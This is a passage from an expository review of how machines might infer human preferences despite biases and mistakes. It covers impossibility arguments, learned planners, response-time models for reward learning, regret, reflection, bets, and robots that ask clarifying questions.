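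This objection makes the theorem less surprising, since nobody can recover from behaviour a preference that doesn't exist, but some answers are still better than others. Bob may have no settled view about smoking and still clearly not want lung cancer, and his assistant still has to decide whether to add cigarettes to the shopping list. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong distinguishes attributing desires to someone in order to predict him, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called taking the intentional stance, from doing so in order to satisfy him. Either reading of Bob is good enough for predicting him, but to satisfy him somebody has to choose between them or find a rule for acting without choosing.

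One commenter on Christiano's essay proposed such a rule: when a person's preference is unclear, the machine should protect her ability to choose for herself, even if she gets somewhat less of what she wants. This seems sensible for Bob. The assistant could leave his cigarettes alone, tell him about the treatment, and let him decide. But the rule is itself a normative assumption, and it can conflict with what someone wants. Under this rule, the assistant would give the student back her phone, even though she had asked a friend to lock it away until she finished her essay.

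## Known goals, response times and experiments as extra data

If an observer can't separate a person's mistakes from her preferences by watching her ordinary choices, he can look for other kinds of evidence, called *auxiliary data*. He can ask her, or study how she behaves when he already knows her goal, how long she takes to choose, and how she reacts when someone deliberately changes her situation. He still needs normative assumptions to interpret this evidence, but they may be narrower and easier to check than an assumption about everything she does.

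### Learning the planner where the goal is known

If the observer knows what someone wants in one task, he can learn how she plans from her behaviour there. He can then use this to interpret her behaviour in tasks where he doesn't know what she wants.

The student left her essay until the last day, and the more steeply she discounted (the larger k was), the more her choices implied that she cared about it. To find out whether k is 1 or 2, the observer could offer her $10 today or $25 tomorrow. With k = 1, the $25 is worth $12.50 to her today, so she waits. With k = 2, it is worth $8.33, so she takes the $10. But if she discounts money more steeply than grades, this test will make the observer overestimate how much she cares about the essay.

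Reddy and colleagues used tasks with known goals to learn people's beliefs about a game. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the whole planner, without specifying which biases it might contain. They represented it with a *value iteration network*, a neural network whose layers imitate repeated Bellman updates. The network takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. To make the policy match someone's behaviour, a program can adjust either the network or the reward function while holding the other fixed.

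Their first method trains the network on tasks whose reward functions the observer knows. It then freezes the network and searches for the reward functions that best explain the person's behaviour in the remaining tasks.

The second method assumes instead that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner on artificial tasks, then uses the network to make an initial estimate of the person's rewards. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit her behaviour. Because the network starts by imitating a perfect planner, it will probably not end up as a planner that pursues the opposite of what she wants.

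Shah and colleagues tested both methods on simulated people in 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. The simulated people were of six kinds: optimal, naive hyperbolic discounting, sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident. The overconfident person exaggerated the probability of the most likely result of each move, and the underconfident person underestimated it. Each kind had one version that always took the action that seemed best and another that chose by the Boltzmann formula.

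For each of the 12 resulting types, the first method received 7,000 policies with known rewards and had to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. The second received 8,000 policies and no rewards. The table shows the true reward a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. In the first two columns, the same network had learned to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann planner and did not adapt to the person.

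| Simulated person | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann | Known goals | Assumed close to optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Naive discounter, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Average of all 12 types | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

Learning the planner helped on average, but Shah told Filan he had expected known goals to help much more. The advantage of known goals came from the noisy versions of the two hyperbolic discounters. Across the other ten types, the second method did slightly better, averaging 88.4 to 87.7.

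When the second method started from an untrained network instead of a perfect planner, its average score fell to 2.6, roughly what a random reward function would earn. Yet this version correctly predicted 72% of the optimal person's moves in grids with new walls, compared with 64% for the version that started from a perfect planner. This is a practical example of the impossibility theorem, because the network and the reward function fitted the behaviour together, but the reward function was useless without that network.

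The network also introduced errors. For the optimal person, an exact planner scored 98.1, while the known-goals method scored 86.9. The exact planner assumed nearly perfect choices, but it beat both learning methods for every biased person without noise. It did badly for some noisy people, scoring 8.7 for two types. Shah and colleagues concluded that the errors from using a neural network as the planner outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, and recommended combining flexible learning with what researchers already know about human biases.

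The scores may also overstate how well all the methods worked. Shah explained to Filan that a good score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. A method could therefore score well while misjudging how much the person valued the other squares.

### Whether biases carry over

Both methods assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. It is also hard to state precisely, because a single planner could technically be sensible in every task with a known goal and perverse in all the others. Shah told Filan that he couldn't formally define "the same". In practice, he relied on neural networks' tendency to learn simple patterns.

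Observers also seldom know exactly what someone wants, so Shah called this version of the problem unrealistic in practice. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets double the chance of winning, so a person who maximises expected utility values them exactly twice as much as one, however she feels about money.

However, this works only if she judges probabilities correctly, which may be what the observer is trying to find out. Suppose each ticket has a 1% chance of winning and she distorts probabilities according to Chan and colleagues' formula for the illusion of control, with n = 2. She will then value two tickets about four times as much as one. An observer who assumes she values them only twice as much will start with the wrong reward function and learn the wrong planner from it.

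### How long a choice takes

The commuter's choices revealed only the product of β, her reliability, and Δ, the difference in value between cycling and the bus. Response times can help separate the two through the *drift-diffusion model*, which psychologists use to explain choices and their timing together.

In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until she has enough to decide. The evidence starts at zero and moves up or down at random, with an average speed μ, called the *drift*. She picks the first option if the evidence reaches an upper boundary, a, and the second if it reaches −a. The drift represents how much more she values the first option, and the boundary represents how much evidence she wants before choosing. If the random movement has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

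P(first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2aμ))

mean time = (a / μ) × tanh(aμ)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The first equation is the two-option Boltzmann formula with β = 2a and Δ = μ, so a person who waits for more evidence chooses more reliably.

Suppose two women are choosing between cycling and the bus. One slightly prefers cycling and weighs the choice carefully, while the other strongly prefers cycling but decides hastily.

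| | Drift μ | Boundary a | Chooses cycling | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preference, careful choice | 0.2 | 1 | 60% | 0.99 |
| Strong preference, hasty choice | 1 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.04 |

An observer who sees only their choices can't tell them apart, because aμ is 0.2 for both. If he also sees their response times, he can score each choice of cycling as +1 and each choice of the bus as −1, then divide the average score by the mean time. In this model, the result equals μ / a, which is 0.2 for the careful woman and 5 for the hasty one. Multiplying aμ by μ / a gives μ², so their drifts are 0.2 and 1.

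This difference matters to an assistant because many of the hasty woman's bus rides are mistakes that a little more thought would prevent. If she waited for as much evidence as the careful woman, she would cycle on 88% of mornings. The careful woman already takes her time and doesn't care very much whether she cycles or takes the bus.

The calculation assumes that the evidence is equally noisy for both women. Doubling a person's drift, boundary and noise (measured as a standard deviation) would leave her choices and response times unchanged, so an observer who doesn't know how noisy the evidence is for each woman can't tell whether one woman's preference is stronger.

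He also has to subtract the time she spends on anything except deciding, such as reading the options or pressing a button. If the times in the table are in seconds and he forgets to subtract half a second for this, he will estimate the careful woman's drift at 0.16, close to the truth, but the hasty woman's at 0.27 instead of 1. For chatbot answers, this time may also depend on the text's length or difficulty.

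### Using response times to train reward models

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, propose adding response times, which cost almost nothing to collect, to the comparisons that companies use to train AI systems. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025), which presents an estimation method for economists, notes that even experiments designed for other purposes often have time stamps from which researchers can recover response times.

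Response times are most useful when someone nearly always chooses the same option. With a = 1 and a drift of 3, a person picks her favourite 99.8% of the time, so her choices reveal little about how strongly she prefers it. Sawarni and colleagues' formulas give a standard error of 0.10 for a drift estimated from 10,000 choices between the same two options, and 0.017 if response times are added. Reaching 0.017 from choices alone would take about 34 times as many choices. With a drift of 0.2, response times would hardly improve the estimate if the observer already knew the boundary.

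When a = 1, the drift equals the average choice divided by the mean time. A program could therefore learn the difference in reward between two answers, r, by making (Y − rt)² as small as possible on average. Here Y is +1 or −1, depending on which answer the annotator chose, and t is the mean time for that comparison. But if each comparison occurs only once, the program has to estimate t with another model, and any error in t distorts r. Sawarni and colleagues therefore minimise

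(Y − (T − t)r₀ − rt)²

where T is the time the annotator actually took and r₀ is a rough estimate of r, for example from choices alone. The two terms that contain t nearly cancel when r₀ is close to r, so an error in t does much less damage.

The tests used simulated choices and times, including some based on AI-generated images from a dataset of about 500,000 examples. In one test, the program wasn't given the boundary, which was 2.5. The new method halved the average squared error in the inferred rewards, from 20.2 with choices alone to 10.1. When the program used the inferred rewards to pick between new options, its regret fell by only 18%, because picking the better option doesn't require knowing how much better it is.

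Because the drift-diffusion model generated all the response times, these tests don't show that the method works with real annotators. Sawarni and colleagues also assume that all annotators share one reward function. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) instead gives each annotator their own values and drift.

### Adapting to a new person

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, ask whether a model trained on some people's choices can adapt to a new person from a few examples, without further training. They use a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots. They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer will keep mispredicting some new people, for some distributions of people and questions. This result is narrower than their claim that adapting from choices alone is fundamentally impossible,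 even with unlimited data.

The simplified transformer fails because it averages the new person's choices and then applies a fixed linear rule learned from other people. Suppose one person values an option 1 unit more than the alternative and another values it 3 units more. With β = 1, their average choices are 0.46 and 0.91, again counting the two options as +1 and −1. A rule that multiplies these averages by 2.16 estimates the first person's difference correctly but estimates the second person's as 1.96 instead of 3.

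A statistician who knew the Boltzmann formula could recover the 3 from the same choices, so the theorem describes a limit of this kind of model, not a lack of information in the choices. Dividing the average choice by the average response time gives a number proportional to the difference in value. The transformer can then use the same multiplier for everyone, provided everyone has the same boundary. The proof also requires several people with the same preferences to answer each question, so that their times can be averaged.

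Sun and colleagues then tested a larger transformer, GPT-2. With simulated people unlike those in its training data, response times raised its accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5%. They also used data from 42 real people who had chosen between pairs of foods, knowing they would receive one food from the chosen pair at random. After 16 examples from people it hadn't seen in training, the model predicted 63.1% of choices without response times and 70.5% with them. After four examples, the figures were 58.1% and 60.5%.

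So real response times contain useful information about what people will choose, but better predictions of food choices don't show that the model has separated mistakes from preferences. An annotator who is drawn to confident answers may pick a wrong one quickly, and a smoker may reach for a cigarette without hesitating. The drift-diffusion model treats both as strong preferences. Both Sawarni and colleagues and Sun and colleagues use versions in which the evidence starts exactly halfway between the two boundaries. These versions can't represent a default that favours one option before the person has considered either.

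A slow choice is also ambiguous. In the drift-diffusion model, it suggests that the options are close in value or that the person is cautious. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes, however, may be searching further ahead and may end up with a very clear preference. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses response times to learn how strong people's preferences are, also discusses complications in the link between response speed and preference strength. An observer therefore has to decide what the person was doing during that time before using it to infer what they want.

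### Changing the situation

In an experiment, such as the devaluation test for habits, the observer changes something about a person's situation and measures how her behaviour changes. *From Observation to Intervention* works out mathematically when such experiments can reveal a bias that watching alone can't.

Its simulated user repeatedly chooses among options that can succeed or fail, such as recipes. She estimates how often each one succeeds and tends to choose those that seem best, but sometimes tries others. The observer sees which recipe she chooses but not how it turns out.

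Suppose a cook consistently mistakes half of her failures for successes. If two recipes really succeed 60% and 40% of the time, she will perceive success rates of 80% and 70%. She will then behave exactly like an unbiased cook whose recipes really succeed that often. The paper proves that no record of choices, however long, can distinguish the two cooks if they start with the same beliefs. In simulations, programs that tried to tell them apart were right half the time, no better than guessing. An observer who also saw how the dishes turned out could distinguish them.

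The paper also considers confirmation bias, in which she is more likely to overlook a failure if she already expects success. In one version, the probability that she notices a failure is (1 − m)², where m is how often she expects the recipe to succeed. She notices a quarter of her failures if she expects success half the time, but only 1% if she expects it 90% of the time. She may therefore go on using a bad recipe forever. In a simulation with four options, biased users had lost 17 times as much reward as unbiased ones after 1,000 rounds.

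To detect this bias, the observer makes the cook's favourite recipe fail several times in a row and watches whether she gives it up. Suppose she starts out expecting it to succeed 83% of the time, as if she had seen five successes and one failure. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased cook expects it to succeed only 23% of the time and will probably try something else. A cook who counts all 16 failures as successes expects it to succeed 95% of the time and carries on.

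In simulations with these starting beliefs, 16 forced failures were enough to tell the two types apart about 95% of the time, assuming both types were equally common. A gentler version changed the result only when the user chose the recipe for herself. It took 27 rounds, but unbiased users had only 9.6 forced failures on average. The paper's general formula gave a much more conservative figure of 260 rounds.

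The bias in these simulations was extremely strong, with the biased cook at first noticing only about one failure in 3,600. The theorem guarantees an error rate of at most 10% only if a calculated upper limit on her chance of ever noticing a forced failure is no more than one in 60. In simulations, the test also worked for considerably weaker biases, but it became slower and eventually failed as biased and unbiased users became more alike.

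| Bias | Watching choices only | Forcing failures |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudges results in a fixed way | Can't identify it | Can't identify it if she only overlooks successes; unknown if she also mistakes failures for successes |
| Confirmation bias | Unknown | Can identify it if it is strong enough |

Forced failures can't distinguish a cook who overlooks only successes from an unbiased cook with less reliable recipes, because both would notice the failures and react to them in the same way.

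Even to detect confirmation bias, the observer has to know how confident the cook was before the test. If she had made the dish successfully 500 times and failed once, 16 more failures would lower an unbiased cook's estimate of the recipe's success rate only from 99.8% to 96.7%. She would be right to keep using the recipe, and might reasonably suspect that somebody had tampered with the oven. An observer who thought she had made it only six times would wrongly conclude that she was biased.

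The paper includes no tests on human users and acknowledges that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for a real service. It recommends prohibiting fabricated outcomes and using low-stakes tests that people have consented to. It notes that identifying a bias doesn't by itself correct it or make the user better off.

Giving someone true information is a less troubling experiment. The observer could time the commuter's bicycle ride, tell her how long it takes, and see whether she stops taking the bus. If she does, a false belief probably explains her earlier choices. But this conclusion assumes the information changed only her belief about the journey. She might have started cycling because she could tell the observer thought she should.

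## What people say about their own choices

An observer who wants to know why the commuter started cycling after learning how short the ride was could ask her. Suppose she answers, "I thought it took an hour, and I wish I had cycled all year." He then learns that taking the bus was a mistake and what kind of mistake it was, which he couldn't have learned from a record of her trips. But her answer is also behaviour, and he can't use it without assuming something about how it relates to what she wants.

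### Regret

In *Normative assumptions: regret*, Armstrong proposes assuming that the regret people feel and express reflects what they really want. Because this assumption is normative, he regards it as part of the definition of a person's reward function.

In his example, someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random. She says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the iPhone. Without further assumptions, she might still prefer the iPhone, because speaking is an action like any other and she might like saying "I'm happy" after receiving a sword. The regret rule excludes this, but it doesn't show that she is rational. She could be an anti-rational person who wants the sword and tries to lie about it, but fails.

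The observer can learn more if she can influence which gift she gets. If she tries to get the sword and is then pleased with it, the observer can conclude that she is good at getting what she wants. She might be rational about gifts and anti-rational about speech, but that explanation is more complicated, and it becomes less plausible the more often her actions match her words. Preferring the simpler explanation couldn't distinguish the commuter from her perverse double, but it does help once the observer has fixed what regret means.

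The rule works for the commuter who overestimated the ride, but it fails when a good decision turns out badly. Suppose the bus is worth 1 to her and cycling is worth 2, except on one morning in fifty, when she gets a puncture and the trip is worth −10. Cycling is then worth 1.76 on average, so she is right to cycle. On the morning of the puncture she says, "I should have taken the bus." An observer who treats all regret as a sign of error will wrongly conclude that cycling was a mistake. Her regret does show that she prefers a bus ride to a puncture.

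Armstrong's follow-up, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (2017), distinguishes regret about an outcome from regret about one's own action. The second kind, as in "Why didn't I stop to think?", is better evidence of an error. But people don't always separate the two when they speak, and after a puncture many would blame themselves for not checking the tyres.

Whether people express regret also depends on who is listening. Someone who warmly thanks a formal relative for an iPhone may still wish it had been a sword. Armstrong concedes that such exceptions greatly weaken the argument from simplicity, because the observer now needs a complicated account of when regret is genuine. He suggests also asking people whether regret expressed in a given situation is likely to be sincere. A commenter pointed out that some people might regret whatever they choose, so their regret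 would reveal nothing about their preferences.

Armstrong also warns against relying on regret alone, because the result could be a machine that merely minimises regret. An assistant could minimise regret by never telling the commuter how short the ride is.

### Emotions and stories

The follow-up examines why almost everyone agrees that anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, is a bias. Logic can't settle whether it is one, because before we call someone inconsistent, we have to decide which differences between two situations matter. For example, a man who prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch isn't being inconsistent, because his appetite has changed.

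Armstrong imagines three versions of the anchoring experiment. In the first, people hear a random number before making an offer. In the second, the seller insults or compliments them instead. The third is the same as the second, except that the exchange is broadcast to the world. He expects compliments to raise people's offers, as high numbers do. He would call the first effect a bias and the third perfectly rational, with the second in between. He thinks this is because people count strong emotions, and the stories they tell about themselves, as sources of real preferences, and hearing a random number in a quiet classroom involves neither.

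Applied to emotions, this rule gives a sensible answer for a buyer who walks away from a rude seller, since she probably cares how people treat her. It gives a worse answer for the woman with the furious email. Her anger is strong and clearly relevant to her, so the rule would count sending the email as something she wants, even if she disagrees an hour later.

The stories people tell about themselves can reveal a goal that a short record of their behaviour misses. A student who sees herself as someone who keeps her word may be doing exercises every evening because she promised her mother. But a man who sees himself as a devoted father may say that he works late for his children when he is avoiding them. Armstrong also notes that people tend to dismiss small, isolated preferences as quirks because they don't fit the story. An assistant that reasons this way may fail to book a window seat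 for someone who always wants one.

A commenter added that any supposed bias could be a preference if the person enjoyed it. Someone who loved being anchored might happily pay extra for it. We reject this because we don't think people care about such things, and we rely on that belief to tell the bias from a preference.

Armstrong would build such beliefs into a machine before letting it interpret people's answers. Researchers would choose the main emotions and narratives, train the machine to recognise them, and then let it study what people say and ask its own questions. He admits that this still relies on human answers at every stage, and that different cultures would resolve the inconsistencies differently. He claims only that it would be more stable than letting a machine invent its own categories.

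### Choosing again after reflection

An observer can let someone choose again instead of interpreting what she says about a past choice. This assumes that time, advice and a chance to try the options bring people's choices closer to their values. Healthcare Economist's *revealed preferences* (2008) quotes two such recommendations from Beshears and colleagues. One is to make people choose actively rather than rely on a default. The other is to give more weight to choices people make after long experience, because in most stable environments their first choices are probably further from what is best for them.

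Christiano has defined what a machine should pursue as whatever a person would settle on if she could reflect for as long as she liked, in good conditions and with all the help she wanted. She would correct her own mistakes, so nobody would have to list them in advance. But the definition still depends on normative assumptions about which conditions are good and which help is advice rather than persuasion.

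Some experiments suggest that reflection reveals mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck, in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave people an incentive to report which standard axioms of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The participants then chose between lotteries, and when a choice broke an axiom they had endorsed, they could reconsider. Many revised their choices to fit the axiom. An observer can therefore judge the choices by a standard the participants chose themselves, but must still assume that the axiom reflects what they want better than the original choice did, and that they weren't just trying to look consistent to the experimenters.

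Tosun and Navarro-Martinez, in *Mistakes versus Preferences in Games*, used a similar procedure for economic games but found that most departures from what economists consider rational were preferences, which people kept when they reconsidered. An observer who treated all of these departures as errors would have misread what people wanted. Tosun and Navarro-Martinez note that other games and principles need testing.

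Reflection can also take someone further from her values. A woman who thinks hard about which flat to rent may give too much weight to things she can easily compare, such as floor area, and too little to how she felt when she walked in. An adviser may talk her into choosing the flat the adviser prefers. Choices made with more experience can also depart from a person's values. A smoker lighting his thousandth cigarette has far more experience than he had at his first, but he may also be addicted.

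Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, explain why a person's own choices can't settle which of her choices should count. A woman might refuse pain relief in advance, then ask for it during labour. If someone asks her beforehand which decision doctors should follow, she will again be judging before she is in pain, so her answer can't establish whether that is a better time to judge than during labour. She could make a further choice about whether that answer should count, but it would raise the same problem, and there is no natural place to stop.

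### Discarding choices made under bad conditions

The economists Bernheim and Rangel want to judge what is good for people without inferring their hidden goals. Their basic rule is that option x is better for someone than option y if she never chooses y when x is available. The rule cannot rank the two options for a commuter who sometimes cycles and sometimes takes the bus. The more of her choices an observer may discard, the more options the rule can rank, so its results depend heavily on which choices those are.

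Bernheim and Rangel propose discarding a choice as evidence of what a person wants if she misunderstood her options. She might have overlooked some of them, forgotten a relevant fact, or wrongly predicted the consequences. They define a mistake as a choice that she makes under such a misunderstanding and that contradicts the choices she makes when she understands her options. For example, American visitors to Britain are sometimes hurt because they look only to the left before stepping into the road, even though they know the traffic comes from the right. An observer should infer what they want from the choices they make when they are paying attention to the traffic.

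Evidence for discarding a choice can come from outside a person's choices. If a man chooses differently when part of the information is in writing, and we learn that the room was too dark to read in, we would rely on the choice he made when he heard everything. His own statement can be enough if he says that he chose wrongly because he missed or misunderstood something. This test is narrower than Armstrong's regret rule, and it gives the right answer about the puncture, because the cyclist regrets her bad luck but hadn't misunderstood anything.

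Separating the options from the conditions of choice requires a normative judgment. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of a person's situation, so it can change what is good for her, but they treat exposure to a random number as only a condition of choosing. They accept that other economists may separate the two differently. Disqualifying a choice because it came from faulty processing is also a normative judgment. In earlier work on addiction, they argued from neuroscience that repeated use of a drug disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when the user sees cues associated with the drug. They concluded that choices made away from those cues should guide policy.

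On this view, Bob's assistant should ignore what he does when he smells smoke and follow what he arranges in advance. Someone who thinks Bob values smoking could accept all the neuroscience and still object that the smell reminds him of what he enjoys. For such disputes, Bernheim and Rangel suggest provisionally excluding the suspect choice, then checking whether the conclusion changes when it is included again. This makes the disagreement easier to find but does not resolve it.

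If nearly all of someone's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia, one proposal is to substitute the choices of similar people whose judgement is intact. Its proponents acknowledge that this is paternalism.

### Finding mistakes through bets

Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, look for mistakes by measuring beliefs. The observer uses bets to find out what someone believes, then compares those beliefs with the true probabilities. If they differ, the observer looks for a general theory of the person's mistake and uses it to infer her preferences from her other choices.

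Suppose a fair coin is about to land, and a woman believes it will land tails with probability p. She names the highest price q at which she will bet on tails, and the experimenter then draws a price r at random between 0 and 1. If r is below q, she bets on tails and wins $1 with probability 1 − r if the coin lands tails. Otherwise she bets on heads and wins $1 with probability r if it lands heads. By her own estimate, her chance of winning is p(1 − r) if she bets on tails and (1 − p)r if she bets on heads. Tails is the better bet exactly when p is greater than r, so she does best by naming q = p, and the experimenter can read her belief from the price she names.

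In Köszegi and Rabin's example, a woman puts the chance of a coin landing tails at 0.5 before seeing any flips, 0.55 after six heads and 0.45 after six tails. She seems to believe in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that tails is "due" after a run of heads. After six heads, she prefers to get blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, she prefers the reverse. Someone with correct beliefs would see an even chance of each fruit in both arrangements. Her mistaken beliefs help explain her choices: each time, she picks what she believes is a 55% chance of blueberries, so she probably likes them more.

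The normative assumption is that she values a dollar equally whichever way the coin lands. Without it, the observer could say that she has accurate beliefs and likes betting on a change. Köszegi and Rabin call that theory "wacky", and few people would disagree. They also argue that standard economics relies on assumptions of this kind. Even a perfectly rational woman who always picks cake over a painful death might, in principle, prefer the death if someone imposed it on her without giving her a choice, and none of her choices can rule this out.

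An observer could use bets to discover that the commuter overestimates the ride, and to detect some mistakes about future behaviour. For example, someone who is hungry now might bet that she will order a full meal later, then order only a starter because she is no longer hungry. The method is less useful for Bob. Bets might show that he knows the risk of lung cancer precisely, but he could still be addicted. To infer preferences, Köszegi and Rabin often also need to assume that people don't make mistakes in certain circumstances. Bernheim and Rangel need a similar assumption to decide which choices to keep.

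### Robots that ask about what they missed

Robotics researchers have begun to use questions to resolve a narrower ambiguity. Suppose a woman shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She keeps the cup upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on the cup. In May 2026, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, wrote this as

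P(trajectory) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ)

where φᵢ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much she cares about it, and βᵢ is how reliably she attends to it. If βᵢ is zero, her demonstrations contain no information about θᵢ. Their method compares how much each feature varies with how much it varies in simulations where the demonstrator does or doesn't attend to it. The robot then names the features she seems to have neglected and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account.

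Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. The researchers told them the four objectives of the task, so the true goal was known. On a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst test trajectories, the quality of the behaviour that the robot learned to prefer rose by 0.021 when the robot named the neglected feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed people its current attempt. These changes are small, and much of the benefit came from the analysis. The method weighted demonstrations on the assumption that people had attended to the named feature, but only in the condition where the robot named one. When the researchers applied the same weights in every condition, the differences were no longer significant.

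The explanations did affect what people tried to teach. Those who watched the robot's attempt often misidentified the feature it had got wrong, while those who heard the explanation, which named the feature, overwhelmingly reported concentrating on it. However, the explanation didn't significantly reduce their workload, and only five of the twelve people preferred it.

In October, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person taught well and discards its estimates for the neglected ones. It then asks her to compare pairs of trajectories that help it learn about those neglected features. In simulations, this gave results 13.0% better on average than a standard method after five questions, and 30.8% better in the best case. In a study with another 12 people, who answered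 ten questions per task, targeting the questions and explaining them each significantly improved the inferred reward function, and doing both worked better than either alone. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer.

Some participants disliked having to focus on one feature. One wasn't sure how much to prioritise it over the others, and another preferred to balance them all. The simulations suggest that their concern was justified. When the demonstrator had neglected a single feature, results with explanations improved at first and then declined, because her answers showed how she ranked trajectories on that feature but not how she would trade it off against the others.

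The person has the final say on each feature the robot asks her about, but she doesn't choose which features it asks about. The user studies gave the robot the correct neglected feature. In normal use, the robot would diagnose it from her demonstrations, and a language model would first remove features it classifies as irrelevant. In the May experiments, the model was prompted for what "a typical human" would consider necessary. If she cares about keeping the cup away from a bowl of fruit and most people don't, the robot may never ask her about it.

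### Who decides that a judgement is biased

Horter and colleagues give a language model more authority. For each comparison between two chatbot answers, it estimates the probability D that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is now the threshold at which a choice starts to lose most of its weight, and k sets how sharply this happens. The estimate depends on which answer she chose. An annotator who avoids a trap that catches most people therefore keeps nearly full weight.

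Giving some judgements less weight can reverse the overall result. With β fixed at 1, the confident wrong answer scores 0.85 higher than the hesitant right one, because 70% of annotators' choices favoured it. Suppose instead that k = 10 and θ = 0.5, and the language model estimates D at 0.9 for choices of the confident answer and 0.1 for choices of the hesitant one. β is then 0.02 for the first group and 0.98 for the second, and the right answer scores 3.9 higher, even though most choices favoured the wrong one. If the language model swapped the two estimates, the wrong answer would score 5.6 higher.

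Horter and colleagues tested the method with simulated annotators who chose the biased answer three times out of four. After training on about 30 kinds of bias, a chatbot gave the unbiased answer to 67.6% of test questions, compared with 42.4% before this training and less than 2% when β was fixed. The improvement over fixed β depended heavily on how often the language model detected each bias. It was above 80 percentage points for the 21 biases the model detected more than 85% of the time, but at most one point for the four it detected less than 55% of the time.

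The designers of the published dataset that supplied the test questions decided what counted as a bias. The "unbiased" answer was whichever option scored as least biased on the dataset's own measure. The language model applied this standard, and the researchers checked the model against 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversed its verdicts where it was consistently wrong.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people explicitly say risks paternalism. They reply that they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is convincing for the best-known example. Many people who read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. The reply is less convincing for the sunk cost fallacy,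 which they also tested. Someone who finishes a dull book because she paid for it may be making a mistake, or she may like finishing what she starts.

### Modelling the speaker

Any method that infers goals from people's statements needs a model of why people make them. Suppose a woman says she loves a present, and an observer initially thinks she is equally likely to like or dislike it. If she liked it, she would say this 95% of the time, whether to a friend or to the aunt who gave it to her. If she disliked it, she would say it 10% of the time to the friend and 90% of the time to the aunt. Hearing her say it to the friend therefore raises the probability that she likes it from 50% to 90%, while hearing her say it to the aunt raises it only to 51%.

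Polite answers are fairly easy to allow for because the speaker knows what she really thinks. In *confabulation*, a person sincerely gives a reason that had nothing to do with her choice. For example, a driver who turned left out of habit might say that she felt like seeing the lake, and believe it. An observer who trusts her will wrongly infer that she values seeing the lake, the same mistake he would have made by watching her without asking.

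People also evade questions. If an employer asks the commuter whether she enjoys cycling to work and she talks about the lack of showers, she may dislike cycling or may just want showers. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. She might agree that she would rather arrive dry, and also that she would rather get some exercise. Both answers can be honest, and neither shows whether she prefers the bus or the bicycle.

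Researchers could train a program to recognise unreliable statements, but Armstrong points out that it would need examples that people had labelled as lies or half-truths. Those labels are also human statements. If speakers label their own words, they can mislead the program twice, first in the statement and again in the label. If other people do the labelling, the program learns one group's biased opinions about what another group says.

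The observer can test some statements, such as the driver's claim about the lake, against behaviour. But this won't help if Bob says he would rather smoke than live longer, because he refuses the treatment whether or not that is true.
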